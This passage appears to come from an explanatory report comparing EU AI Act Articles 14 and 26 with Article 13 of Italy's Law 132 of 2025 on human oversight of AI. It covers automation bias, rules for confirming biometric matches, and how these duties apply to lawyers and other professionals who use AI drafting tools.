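| Article 14, EU AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| Article 26, EU AI Act | Organisations that use those systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; logs kept for at least six months |
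| Article 13, Italian Law 132 of 2025 | Lawyers, accountants and other professionals | AI only in a supporting role, with human intellectual work predominating; clear information for the client about the systems used |

Article 26 partly meets Elish's objection, because it requires that overseers have authority and support as well as training. Article 14 is weaker on automation bias. It requires the system to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely on its output, but the physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice after a 20-hour course on AI. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work. Neither article requires an organisation to measure how many errors its overseers catch, although Green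 wants that evidence before anyone relies on the overseers.

These articles will not apply to most professionals when they draft a document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research, interpret or apply the law, which is not normally the purpose of a private lawyer's drafting tool. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027.

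The Italian law covers private lawyers, but its main test, whether human work predominates, is hard to apply. If a model writes a brief in two minutes and a lawyer spends three hours checking the citations, human work predominates by time, though the model wrote nearly all the words. Article 13 also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on professional discipline and the client's contract. The duty to inform the client is clearer. It is also more useful than a duty to tell a court which tool the lawyer used, because a client can object or negotiate the fee, although a client who knows the tool's name still doesn't know whether anyone opened the cited authorities.
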